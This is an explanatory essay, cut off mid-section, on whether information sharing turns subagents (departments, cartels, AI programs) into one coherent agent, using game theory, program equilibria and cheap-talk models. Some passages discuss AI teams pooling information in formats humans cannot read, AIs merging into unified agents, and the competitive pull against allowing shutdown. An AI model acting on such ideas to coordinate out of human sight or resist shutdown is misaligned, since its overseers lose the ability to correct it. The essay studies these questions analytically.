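# Does sharing information turn an agent's parts into one coherent agent?

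## What does it mean for many parts to act as one agent, and why might shared information do it?

Many things that people treat as single agents are made of parts that could pursue different goals. A firm has departments, a state has ministries, an animal has cells, and developers now build teams of AI programs that split a job among themselves. Some philosophers and psychologists think an individual mind is also made of such parts. Proposed explanations for why the parts sometimes act as one agent include a boss, a common enemy, a good set of rules and shared information. According to an argument found in both biology and writing about AI, parts that share a memory, read one another's messages and act from a common state will cooperate more easily, and the whole will come to pursue one consistent set of goals.

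### Parts, wholes and coherence

A part, or subagent, of a larger system is a component that an observer can usefully describe as having its own information and aims. A system of such parts is a composite agent if the observer can also usefully describe the whole system as pursuing goals. A shipping department counts as a part if "shipping wants fewer returns" helps predict what the department does, and the firm counts as a composite agent if "the firm wants to enter the Polish market" helps predict what the firm does. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who studies what he calls hierarchical agency, takes this test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett's "intentional stance" means treating a thing as though it had beliefs and desires, and seeing whether this improves predictions. Kulveit is looking for systems where the stance improves predictions about both the parts and the whole.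 He admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates such systems from "a bunch of agents hanging out together".

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalised the test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. One of their examples is the actor-critic design, a common way to build a program that learns from reward. The actor chooses actions to get high scores from the critic, and the critic adjusts its scores to match the actual reward. Neither component maximises reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues proved that a simpler model with one reward-maximising agent gives the same predictions as the two-component model, including about what happens when someone interferes with the components.

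They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, each country voting on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted each country's pollution by treating it as one agent with one utility function. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which charges voters in a way that gives them a reason to vote honestly, the prediction error was 95.0% lower than that of a baseline that ignored the change. Under median voting it was 88.6% lower. When a randomly drawn citizen decided, the prediction was 9.3% worse than the baseline. The simulation varied the voting rule but not what the citizens knew about one another, so the way a group makes decisions is a possible explanation, besides shared information, of why it behaves like an agent.

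"Pursuing goals" is still a weak description. Coherence, in the strict sense, means acting as if maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function. For an option A with possible consequences x₁ to xₙ, probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and a function u that gives each consequence a number, the expected utility is

EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose someone values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk with an umbrella at 8 and a soaking at 0. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it is worth 8 whatever the weather, so the person takes it. If the chance of rain drops to 10%, leaving it at home is worth 9, so the person leaves it. Coherence requires the same utility function u to fit all of a person's choices together, so one such choice can't establish it.

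A composite agent can fail to act as one agent when its parts make inconsistent trade-offs. Suppose a firm's purchasing department pays £10 to avoid an hour's delay, and the same afternoon its shipping department accepts an hour's delay to save £5. Either decision might be sensible alone, but together they leave the firm £5 poorer and no faster, and no single way of valuing its time and money would justify both. The argument from shared information starts from the intuition that if one department had seen what the other was doing, somebody would probably have stopped it.

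A subtler way to lack a utility function is to have incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a person torn between a career in the military and one as a priest. A slightly higher army salary doesn't settle the choice, as it would if the person considered the two careers exactly equal. Completeness, the requirement that one rank every pair or count it as a tie, is among the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility in 1944. Without it, there may be no single utility function that represents the person's preferences. A set of utility functions may represent them instead, which the encyclopedia compares to the members of a committee.

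The committee can be a literal one. John Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?*, imagines two people who must agree unanimously before they swap their pizza for another. One cares only about pepperoni, the other only about mushrooms. Offered a swap between the two toppings, the pair keeps whatever it already has, in either direction. Nobody can lead such a committee round in a circle and charge it at every step, so its conduct is orderly, and yet no utility function over toppings describes it. (Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable this is, arguing in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members would gain from a contract that fills in the missing rankings.)

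### What it takes to share information

Information integration is the degree to which the other parts have access to what one part knows and act on it. It is unrelated to phi, integrated information theory's proposed measure of consciousness. Integration requires both access and action, so a report that everyone receives but nobody opens does not contribute to it. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, describes the limiting case, in which agents never read one another's outputs and are therefore equivalent to separate agents, however capable each one is.

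Integration takes three forms, which the sales and production departments of a furniture maker can illustrate. The departments have shared memory if both write to and read from one order book. They have transparent communication if each can learn the other's information, reasoning or plans by asking or looking. For example, production can open the emails in which sales worked out its forecast and find that the figure for March depends on one large customer who hasn't signed. They are in a common state if both go by the same current beliefs when they act, so that when sales promises 400 chairs by Friday, production is already cutting wood for 400. Neither of the first two forms guarantees a common state, because production may have last checked the order book on Monday, and the departments can understand each other's reasoning and still disagree.

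Monitoring, a narrower notion, is how well each part can tell what the others have done. A time clock at a factory gate, for example, provides some monitoring but almost no insight into anyone's plans.

Internal opacity, the opposite of integration, means that some parts hold information or take actions that other parts cannot see. People easily confuse it with opacity to an outside observer, but either can exist without the other. Members of a price-fixing ring may share everything with one another while hiding it from the regulator. A police officer may watch two suspects in separate cells who cannot see each other. Among AI systems, a team of programs might pool all it knows in a format that no human can read. Another team's members might have no access to one another's logs, even though an operator reads them all.

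The two kinds of opacity can also interact. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another, suggests in *Coalitional agency* that a subagent on the side of humans might gain influence within an AI because it could easily warn people about the others, even if it never did. In that case openness among the parts would help the outsider, because a part can only report what it can see.

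### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the case for expecting coherence from shared information goes as follows.

1. Parts with partly different aims lose gains that they could have had together, because they cannot see what the others know, cannot trust what the others promise, or cannot agree on terms.
2. Information integration removes these obstacles.
3. Parts that cooperate fully end up acting on one set of goals.
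4. Integration pays, so natural selection, training or deliberate design will supply it.
5. Capable composite agents therefore tend toward coherence.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, contains an example that fits the first two premises. Two copies of the same model are told to book flights, one to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. Each might accept any flight, or both might insist on their own destination. Suppose the Istanbul copy controls access to a corporation run by AI agents, and the Copenhagen copy asks it for management permissions. While the Istanbul copy is unsure what the other wants, it will hedge and protect itself, and the two will miss out on whatever they could have achieved with shared permissions. As it becomes more confident that they have the same goals, it can grant more permissions.

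The argument is weak here because the permissions depend on confidence that the goals match, and a full view of the other copy's instructions could destroy that confidence as easily as build it. The three obstacles in premise 1 also differ in how much ignorance causes them. Integration deals directly with the failure to see. It helps with trust if the parts can check on one another and act on a breach. It helps much less with agreement. For example, two departments that know exactly what a joint project would earn can still disagree about which of them books the profit.

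Premise 4 is a forecast about incentives. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that AIs will probably coordinate far more easily than humans do, for example by merging into coherent unified agents, and that this ability is likely to be an important part of what makes an AI competitive. On that view, a safety measure can put an AI at a disadvantage that is easy to overlook, since an AI that allows humans to shut it down seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't. More recently, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counted large collectives of AI agents among four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside scale, new paradigms and self-improvement. If this is right, developers have a strong motive to make such collectives work well, though it is less obvious that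 a collective works best when every member sees everything.

Premise 3 carries the most weight and is the least clear of the five, because "cooperate fully" can mean two different things.

### Cooperation and merger

Parts that learn more about one another may stay distinct, each with its own aims, but cooperate more by making and keeping more bargains. Or they may merge, so that they no longer have separate information or interests. Cooperation requires separate parts, so it ends once a merger is complete.

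In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, Dai (2008) compared two options for a pair of corporations. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, of enforcing contracts, and of deals missed because one side knows something the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the expense of getting managers and staff to serve the firm's interests when their own differ. Dai thought AIs might avoid agency costs. Two AIs could build a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, verify its design once, during construction, and transfer all their information and assets to it. Dai tentatively inferred that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

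Sharing information plays a different role for traders than for merging AIs. For traders, asymmetric information is one of three obstacles, so even if they shared everything they knew, they would still have to bargain and would need some way to punish cheating. Merging AIs pool their information, but they also adopt a new utility function, which two firms would not acquire just by sharing all their files. These two parts of a merger may be harder to separate in biology. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) proposes that cells that share signals stay as selfish as before, but the self they serve becomes larger.

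A merger also does not have to produce a coherent agent. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai considers two AIs, one of which wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips and the other at least 60% into staples. Each scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. They cannot both succeed, but they could both fail, by fighting a ruinous war or by taking half the universe each, so they have a reason to negotiate. A merged AI that maximised an equally weighted sum of the two scores would pursue only the goal with the better odds, however small the difference. The AI with the worse odds would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both might accept a merged AI that chose between the goals by something close to a fair coin toss. But an expected-utility maximiser can never value a toss between two results more than the better of the two, so the successor that both AIs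 would accept is not coherent in the strict sense.

Differing beliefs can have the same effect. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which could otherwise buy something worth 2 units. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess, and the guesses differ. Acting separately, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its guess, so it goes ahead. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, and leave the safe alone, so neither AI would agree to merge. Sharing everything they have observed would not help, because they disagree in their priors, the beliefs they held before seeing any evidence.

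### Two players and one board

Chess is the first hard case for the idea that sharing information makes parts into one agent. Both players see the whole board, the score sheet records every past move, and monitoring is perfect, which few firms come close to achieving. Yet the players remain two agents with opposite aims.

Even if the two chess players could read each other's minds as well as see the same board, one would still want exactly the result that the other was trying to avoid. Traps would stop working, but a win for White would still be a loss for Black, so sharing information couldn't lead to a joint gain. Premise 1 is about parts whose aims differ only partly, and which miss something that both could have had. The chess players do have some aims in common. Both want the clock to work, and if both are tired they may want an early draw. They cooperate on these matters, and knowing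 what the other wants makes it easier.

Chess also shows what merger would look like. When one person plays both sides, White and Black share one memory and one set of aims, perhaps to test an opening, and are opponents in name only. An observer who knew only how much of the board each side could see could not tell this game from a world championship match. Merger therefore requires some overlap of aims that comes from something other than the shared view, and the five premises do not explain what that is.

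### The missing theory of levels

Disagreements about premise 3 are hard to settle partly because there is no agreed formal theory of how agents relate to the larger agents they compose. Kulveit regards this as a critical gap in AI safety. He wants a formalism that represents the whole and the parts as the same type of mathematical object, so that a company and its employees are both agents. A less suitable theory might represent the company as a contract instead. He also wants the formalism to allow different beliefs at different levels, and goals about other levels, such as a corporation's aim of making its staff more loyal. He compares the situation to the study of cooperation and conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood a good deal about the subject but hardly anyone suspected that one mathematical theory would apply to all of it.

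In a comment on Kulveit's dialogue, Ngo objected to the word "hierarchical". Three layers that do three different things form a hierarchy, but a theory of them would not be scale-free, meaning it would not take the same form at every level. Ngo prefers "coalitional", because coalitions typically divide into smaller coalitions, as countries divide into provinces and parties into factions. *Coalitional agency* also raises a problem for the cooperative route, which is that subagents inside one mind have no court to enforce their bargains. A later version of an agent may face great pressure to break a burdensome promise made by an earlier version that knew less. Ngo offers only the hope that agents might converge on keeping their past selves' promises because they want their future selves to do the same.

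*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) formalizes part of this question. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, where a higher probability means a stronger preference. An agent's score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. The group's distribution is the product of its members' distributions, each raised to the power of that member's weight, rescaled to sum to 1. A member gains by joining if its expected score is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

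Lee and colleagues proved that when only two outcomes are possible, two members who differ can never both gain from being combined. With three or more outcomes, they sometimes can. For example, two parts might both put 90% on outcome C, while one puts 7% on A and 3% on B and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, their differences over A and B cancel out, C's share rises to 90.8%, and each part's expected score improves slightly, from −0.386 to −0.381. Other groups are so badly matched that no choice of weights benefits every member. Simply averaging the distributions can never make one member better off without harming another. Lee and colleagues explain that averaging amounts to picking a dictator at random. Jørgensen and colleagues, using a quite different formalism, found that this was the one voting rule under which their simulated countries could not pass for agents.

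Neither formalism has a variable for how much the parts know about one another. The closest result is a theorem by Jørgensen and colleagues. Under certain technical conditions, if no part would change its policy in response to the policies and mechanisms around it, the group is an agent only in the trivial sense that anything is, because any behaviour maximises a utility function that values every outcome equally. So for the group to be an agent in a nontrivial sense, at least one part must respond to its surroundings, though not necessarily to the other parts. Jørgensen and colleagues leave a theory that predicts when a group will become an agent to future work.

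## Do parts with different goals cooperate better when they can see one another?

Unlike both of those formalisms, game theory lets us vary how much the players know about one another while keeping everything else fixed. Its standard model of partly conflicting aims is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two departments of a firm rely on the same customer database, and each month each department either keeps its entries in order (cooperates) or skimps (defects). If both cooperate, each gains 2. If only one skimps, it gains 3 and the other loses 1. If both skimp, each gets 0. Whatever the other department does, a department does better by 1 if it skimps, so in a single month two self-interested departments will both skimp and get 0, although both would prefer 2.

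### How much monitoring cooperation needs

Departments that will meet again next month can do better, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other skimps. The threat works only if skimping sometimes comes to light. Let q be the probability that both departments learn of a defection by the end of the month. If they don't, the victim blames its poor month on bad luck. Assume also that there are no false alarms, and that after a detected defection both departments skimp for ever. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures patience: a gain of 1 next month is worth d today. (It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next month.)

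Permanent cooperation is then worth

V = 2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d)

A department that skimps once gets 3 this month. With probability 1 − q it gets away with it and goes back to cooperating, which is worth V from next month on. With probability q it gets nothing more. Skimping is therefore worth 3 + d(1 − q)V, and cooperation holds if

V ≥ 3 + d(1 − q)V

Replacing V with 2/(1 − d) and multiplying through by 1 − d gives 2 ≥ 3(1 − d) + 2d(1 − q), which simplifies to

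d(1 + 2q) ≥ 1

A department that plans to skimp every month until somebody catches it faces exactly the same condition.

If every defection is detected (q = 1), cooperation needs a discount factor d of only 1/3. If half are detected, it needs 1/2, and if one in ten is, about 0.83. With no detection, no discount factor below 1 is enough. So visibility aids cooperation in this example, but only within limits. Departments with d = 0.9 can cooperate if they catch one defection in 18, and better monitoring gains them nothing. Departments with d below 1/3 will skimp even if each sees everything the other does.

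Kandori (1992) generalised the point in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proving that the set of outcomes players can sustain never shrinks when their shared signal about one another's conduct becomes more accurate. Accuracy here follows the statistician David Blackwell's definition, under which signal X is at least as accurate as signal Y if adding noise to X can reproduce Y. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain why the result holds: players who receive a more accurate signal can agree to blur it and carry on as before, so no outcome is lost.

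That reasoning depends on the signal being public. If each player receives private information, nobody can make a player ignore the details, and a player who has promised to ignore them may do better by breaking the promise.

### Reading each other's programs

A part can learn from monitoring what the others have already done. Transparent communication can also let it read the procedure another part will use to decide. People can rarely do this, but computer programs can, because a program is also a text file that other programs can read.

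*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) used this fact to obtain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Each player submits a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits any other program faces one that defects, and gets 0 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

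Players whose programs can read each other can cooperate without future rounds. In the database example, perfect monitoring still required a discount factor of 1/3, because the punishment could only come next month. Here, the response to a defecting program comes in the same round, so even a player who cares nothing about the future has a reason to submit a cooperative program. The players' aims have not changed, and each would still rather have 3 than 2. They also may not cooperate. If both submit a program that always defects, neither can gain by changing only its own program, so mutual defection is an equilibrium too.

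Matching texts is a fragile basis for cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single irrelevant comment to one copy would make the other copy defect against it. Having each program simulate the other and copy its choice would not fix this, because the simulated program would start by simulating the first, and neither would ever finish.

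*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead of simulation. Its program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which isn't obvious, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. The paper presents a proof of this result, first found by Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates".

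1. The code of the second FairBot shows that if A has a proof, then B is true. Likewise, the code of the first shows that if B has a proof, then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true. Anyone who can read the two programs can prove this conditional statement, and so can the proof system that the programs use.
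4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, concerns any proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", for some statement S, then it can prove S itself.
5. Taking "A and B" as S, the system can prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

Löb's theorem resolves the two FairBots' apparent deadlock. It implies that a proof system can prove its own reliability about a statement only if it can already prove that statement. Mutual defection would have been an equally consistent outcome, but the programs avoid it because each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. As long as the proof system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper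 on policies that take other policies as input, presents the same argument as an equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense, in which two FairBots can cooperate and neither player does better by replacing its program.

Unlike Tennenholtz's program, FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in a different programming language, and even with some that use different axioms. A version that searches only through proofs up to a certain length also works, if the limit is high enough. Barasz and colleagues admit that programs of this kind are often very inefficient, so the result is better evidence of what transparency makes possible than of what existing systems do. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer returned to programs that run each other. These are also relatively robust, because they treat two opponents that act the same way alike, however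 the opponents' code is written. All these results assume that the code each program shows is the code it will run, but a part with different aims might have reasons to show false code.

Barasz and colleagues also describe a less generous program, PrudentBot. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it would get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot requires a second proof, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. When a part deals with a program like PrudentBot, having readable code can earn it cooperation only if it would itself defect against a program that always defects.

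### A coin that both parts can see

Economists have known for half a century that information can also prevent a bargain. Suppose a coin toss will give one of two departments a bonus of 100 and the other nothing. Both dislike risk, and each values a bonus of x at √x. If each keeps whatever it wins, its expected value is ½√100 + ½√0 = 5. An agreement before the toss to split the bonus guarantees each department 50, which it values at √50 ≈ 7.07, so both will sign.

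If both departments see how the coin has landed before they sign, the winner has no reason to share, because the loser has nothing to offer in return. Before the toss, each department therefore has an expected value of 5 instead of the 7.07 it could have had, even though neither hides anything or breaks a promise. At that point, each would give up as much as 25 of the guaranteed 50 it would get from sharing to have the coin covered until both had signed.

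Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found this effect in a market where people can trade but cannot change what they produce. If an announcement before trading would reveal whose holdings will turn out to be valuable, a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet. News that arrives after they have traded does not cause this harm. Hirshleifer also noted that people who can redirect production in response to the news have to weigh the gain from doing so against the added risk. Two departments that could use the result of the toss to decide what to manufacture might therefore be right to look at the coin.

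Another of Hirshleifer's examples shows why parts might seek information that doesn't benefit the whole. Everyone in a community has 100 units of corn now, and will have 200 next year in good conditions or 80 in bad. If only one person learns which it will be, they can trade before prices reflect the news, and their expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21. If everybody learns it, prices adjust, everybody ends up with the same corn as before, and expected utility stays at 9.54. How much a part values a piece of information is therefore a poor guide to how much the composite agent would gain from it.

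### Excuses and empty threats

The database example assumed that the departments would carry out their threat, which is a strong assumption because a department that punishes permanently also loses 2 a month. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) showed that cheaper information about a partner's performance can make such threats less credible. A party that knows more about why something went wrong may find it harder to commit to not renegotiating.

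Suppose a factory threatens to drop its supplier if a delivery is late. A good supplier is worth 100 to the factory and a bad one 20. A replacement is equally likely to be either, so it is worth 60 on average. Bad suppliers are late more often, so after a late delivery the factory thinks there is only a 40% chance that its current supplier is good. Keeping that supplier is then worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, so the factory would rather have the replacement. The threat is therefore credible, and a good supplier has a reason to try to deliver on time.

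Now suppose the factory can inspect the supplier's business and learns that this is a good supplier whose lorry broke down. Keeping the supplier is worth 100 and replacing it only 60, so the factory accepts the excuse. A good supplier can foresee this, so it has less reason to maintain its lorries. The factory gains because it no longer drops good suppliers after bad luck. Whether it gains overall depends on how much the lost effort matters, so Crémer claims only that better information can be counterproductive.

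This case is a problem for the argument from shared information, because people usually think that understanding one another's difficulties builds trust. Parts of a composite agent that read each other's reasoning in full would learn every mitigating circumstance, which would give them less reason to drop one another. If they cooperated only because each feared being dropped, they would then cooperate less.

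### The cartel with a secret calculator

A cartel is a composite agent whose parts, the member firms, have strong reasons both to cooperate and to cheat. Economists usually think transparency helps a cartel survive because, as in the database example, members can punish price cuts more easily when they can see them. But some cartels uncovered by the European Commission deliberately avoided transparency. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe how members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator into which each firm secretly entered its own sales. Each firm could then see the total and work out its own market share, but not the others'. Members of the cartels for plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregates.

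These firms were already breaking the law together, so the secrecy is hard to explain as an attempt to obey it. To explain it, Sugaya and Wolitzky first separate three effects of information. Information helps members detect cheating and set the best joint price for current conditions, but it also helps each member work out how best to cheat. Whether transparency helps a cartel depends on which effect is largest.

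Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that the third effect can outweigh the others when the cartel divides up the market so that each firm sells only at home. A firm notices at once if a rival starts selling to its customers, so it doesn't need the rival's sales figures to detect cheating. It also doesn't need to know about demand abroad to set its own price at home. But it can use the figures to work out when selling in a rival's market would be profitable, and at what price. Under these conditions, the firms must be more patient for the arrangement to hold if they have more precise information about one another.

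A simplified version with two firms shows the size of the effect. Each firm has one customer in its home market, who places one order a month. The firm can charge 2 above cost in a slack month and 6 above cost in a busy one. Slack and busy months are equally likely, so a firm that respects the arrangement earns 4 a month on average. If either firm bids for the other's customer, the arrangement ends and both sell at cost for ever.

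Suppose a firm cannot tell whether the other's month is slack or busy. If it bids just under 6, it wins only in a busy month, for an average gain of 3. If it bids just under 2, it always wins but gains only 2. Cheating therefore gains at most 3 on average, against a future loss of 4d/(1 − d), so the arrangement holds if d is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. If the firms share data that reveal which months are busy, a firm can wait for a busy month and gain 6, so the arrangement holds only if d is at least 0.6. Cheating is always detected in both cases, so sharing the data only makes cheating more profitable.

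Sugaya and Wolitzky call their evidence from actual cartels suggestive. They found a weak positive correlation between dividing up markets and sharing only coarse data, and they do not rule out other explanations. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) describes a bidding ring that fits the mechanism more directly. Its members agreed who would win each auction, and when they were worried about defection, they kept the designated winner's bid secret from the designated losers. A loser who wanted to undercut the winner would have to guess that bid, and might break the agreement and still lose the auction.

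The best arrangement can also lie between secrecy and openness. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, a single setting controls both how well firms can see demand in each other's markets and how often they detect a firm's raid on another's market when it wins no sales. At the maximum setting, a firm knows exactly when to raid. At zero, it knows nothing about demand in the other markets, but it can keep trying because failed raids are never detected. At settings in between, it risks being caught in a raid that wins nothing, and firms need less patience to sustain the cartel than at either extreme. The best setting is lower when demand is more persistent, because last month's figures then reveal more about this month's opportunities.

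Software may be able to pick such a compromise deliberately. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies competing firms that use the same pricing algorithm, which observes demand or costs and controls what they learn about it. The firms' joint profit is highest when the algorithm reports the state of the market accurately up to some threshold, and beyond that reports only that the threshold has been passed. The algorithm integrates information from the whole market, but withholding some of it makes the firms' collusion more profitable.

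### Conduct and temptation

The helpful cases mostly involve information about past conduct. When one department can learn that the other skimped last month, it can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages skimping. The harmful cases involve information about circumstances and future temptations, such as who has won the toss, whether the supplier is worth keeping despite its failure, or which month is best for a raid. Such information shows a part that it would now lose something by keeping its own promise or carrying out its own threat. Reading another part's program mainly helps, because it shows how that part will respond to a defection, though if that part cooperates unconditionally, it shows that there will be no response.

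Information about circumstances can still help. Hirshleifer's farmers could use a forecast to plant the right crop. Cartel members sometimes need to know about demand to set the best joint price, but in another of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, that knowledge also lets the firms see when cheating would be most profitable. The more patient the firms are, the more information is best for them, because they can resist larger temptations. Whether a disclosure helps therefore depends on what each member can do with it and how much each values the future, as well as on whether it concerns the market or the members.

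Information about conduct can also undermine cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky built a case in which a record of past prices breaks up a cartel even though costs and demand never change. One firm can keep its rival out of the market by charging a low price, but it is so impatient that it will do so only if it can charge a high price in the next period. If the rival sees the low price, it knows that a high one is coming and enters the market then. If a mediator tells only the first firm when to charge the high price, the rival never thinks a high price is more likely than not, so it stays out. Their proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, though they say that a more complicated construction would widen the range. The proof shows that such cases exist but gives little reason to think they are common.

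A part's conduct can also mislead when the part cares about how it looks. *The wrong kind of transparency* considers an expert who wants to appear able, and distinguishes between a principal seeing the consequences of the expert's action and seeing the action itself. If the principal can see the action, the expert may ignore useful private information and do what people expect an able expert to do. Imagine a forecasting department that has good evidence for an unusual forecast but issues the conventional one because head office reads every draft. Head office gets a worse forecast and finds it harder to learn how able the department is.

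A single agent that maximises one utility function could not suffer any of these losses. Free information cannot lower its expected utility, because it can always choose as it would have without the information. The two departments lose by seeing the coin because the winner cannot be relied on to act as though it hadn't seen it. If they had merged into one agent with one set of goals, the toss would only decide where the money was held. The argument's second premise, that information integration removes the obstacles to cooperation, is therefore most defensible for parts whose aims already agree. When aims differ, a record of who did what will usually help, but a common state also makes every part act on the same view of current opportunities, which may remove the uncertainty that kept a bargain in place.

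## Will parts that want different things tell each other the truth?

Much of what one part of a composite agent knows reaches the other parts only if it tells them, and a part with its own aims may prefer to distort what it reports. Most of the examples so far leave this out, because in them a department either saw something or didn't. The claim that integrating information removes the obstacles to cooperation therefore assumes that parts will communicate honestly once they can.

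### A forecast from a biased department

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of what economists now call cheap talk, which is messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and that nobody can check. Suppose a sales department knows next month's demand t, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. It sends a forecast to production, which chooses an output y. Production wants output to match demand and loses (y − t)². Sales hates running out of stock, so it wants an output of t + b and loses (y − t − b)². Both departments know the bias b, which measures how far their aims diverge.

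Suppose b is 0.1 and production believes whatever sales reports. When demand is 0.5, sales will report 0.6 and get the output it wants. If production learns to subtract 0.1, sales will add 0.2, so exact reports can't remain credible. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares this to an adviser who favours military intervention and tells the president that the conflict is very serious, without mentioning that preference.

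Vaguer reports can be credible. Suppose sales says only whether demand is below or above 0.3, and production makes the average demand for the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When demand is exactly 0.3, sales would like an output of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. When demand is lower it prefers 0.15, and when demand is higher it prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie.

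For other values of b, call the threshold s. Production's two outputs are s/2 and (1 + s)/2, and the point halfway between them must equal s + b:

(1 + 2s)/4 = s + b, so s = ½ − 2b

At b = 0.25 the threshold reaches zero, and sales can convey nothing. With more than two messages, each range of demand must be 4b wider than the one below it. Three ranges therefore fit only if 4b + 8b is less than 1, which requires b to be below about 0.083. Sales can credibly use at most two messages when b = 0.1 and at most seven when b = 0.01.

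These numbers don't depend on the channel's capacity. Sales could send a thousand pages of analysis, and production would still learn only whether demand was above or below 0.3. Even that isn't guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium in which production ignores sales and sales has no reason to say anything useful.

Sales suffers from this too. Production's average loss is 0.083 if it learns nothing, 0.031 with the two messages and zero if it learns demand exactly. Sales's average loss is always higher by b², or 0.01. So sales loses 0.041 with the two messages but would lose only 0.01 if it could commit to complete honesty.

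The cut-off at 0.25 applies to a single message. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides on cheap talk, describes how a longer conversation can do better. With b = 0.1, sales first says whether demand is above 0.2. If it is, each department names a number from 0 to 99 at the same time, and the last two digits of the sum serve as a lottery that neither can rig. With probability 5/9, the lottery lets sales also say whether demand is above 0.4. Sales will admit that demand is low because falsely claiming high demand risks an output of 0.6, far more than it wants. But the scheme reduces production's average loss only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Conversations can convey some information for biases up to about 0.35, and Wolitzky knew of no answer for larger biases.

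### Shared memory and private messages

So far sales has had one reader, but a shared memory has several, which can make reports more or less honest, as Wolitzky notes. Suppose purchasing also wants to match its orders to demand, and sales cares equally about both departments' decisions. Sales wants production to go 0.3 above demand and purchasing to go 0.3 below. It can't tell either department anything credible in a single private message, because 0.3 is more than 0.25. If both read the same entry in a shared memory, any exaggeration that helps sales with production hurts it equally with purchasing. Sales then does best when both match demand exactly, so it can report the exact figure and both can believe it.

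Suppose that sales agrees completely with purchasing but wants production to go 0.6 above demand. In private, sales can tell purchasing the exact truth. In a shared memory, its average bias is 0.3, so its entry is worthless to both purchasing and production. In this case, replacing private messages with a shared memory would leave the firm less integrated.

It can also help if two departments both know demand. Production can then threaten to choose an output that both dislike whenever their reports disagree, and full honesty may be an equilibrium. The threat is less reliable if a department sometimes makes honest mistakes. When the departments' biases are large and the only question is how much to produce, even a small chance of such mistakes rules out full honesty.

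### Bargaining over a machine

Parts also need to know how much each of them values something. Suppose one department wants to use its budget to buy a machine from another. Each knows only its own valuation, and each valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The machine should change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can ensure this if both sides can refuse to take part and nobody outside adds money.

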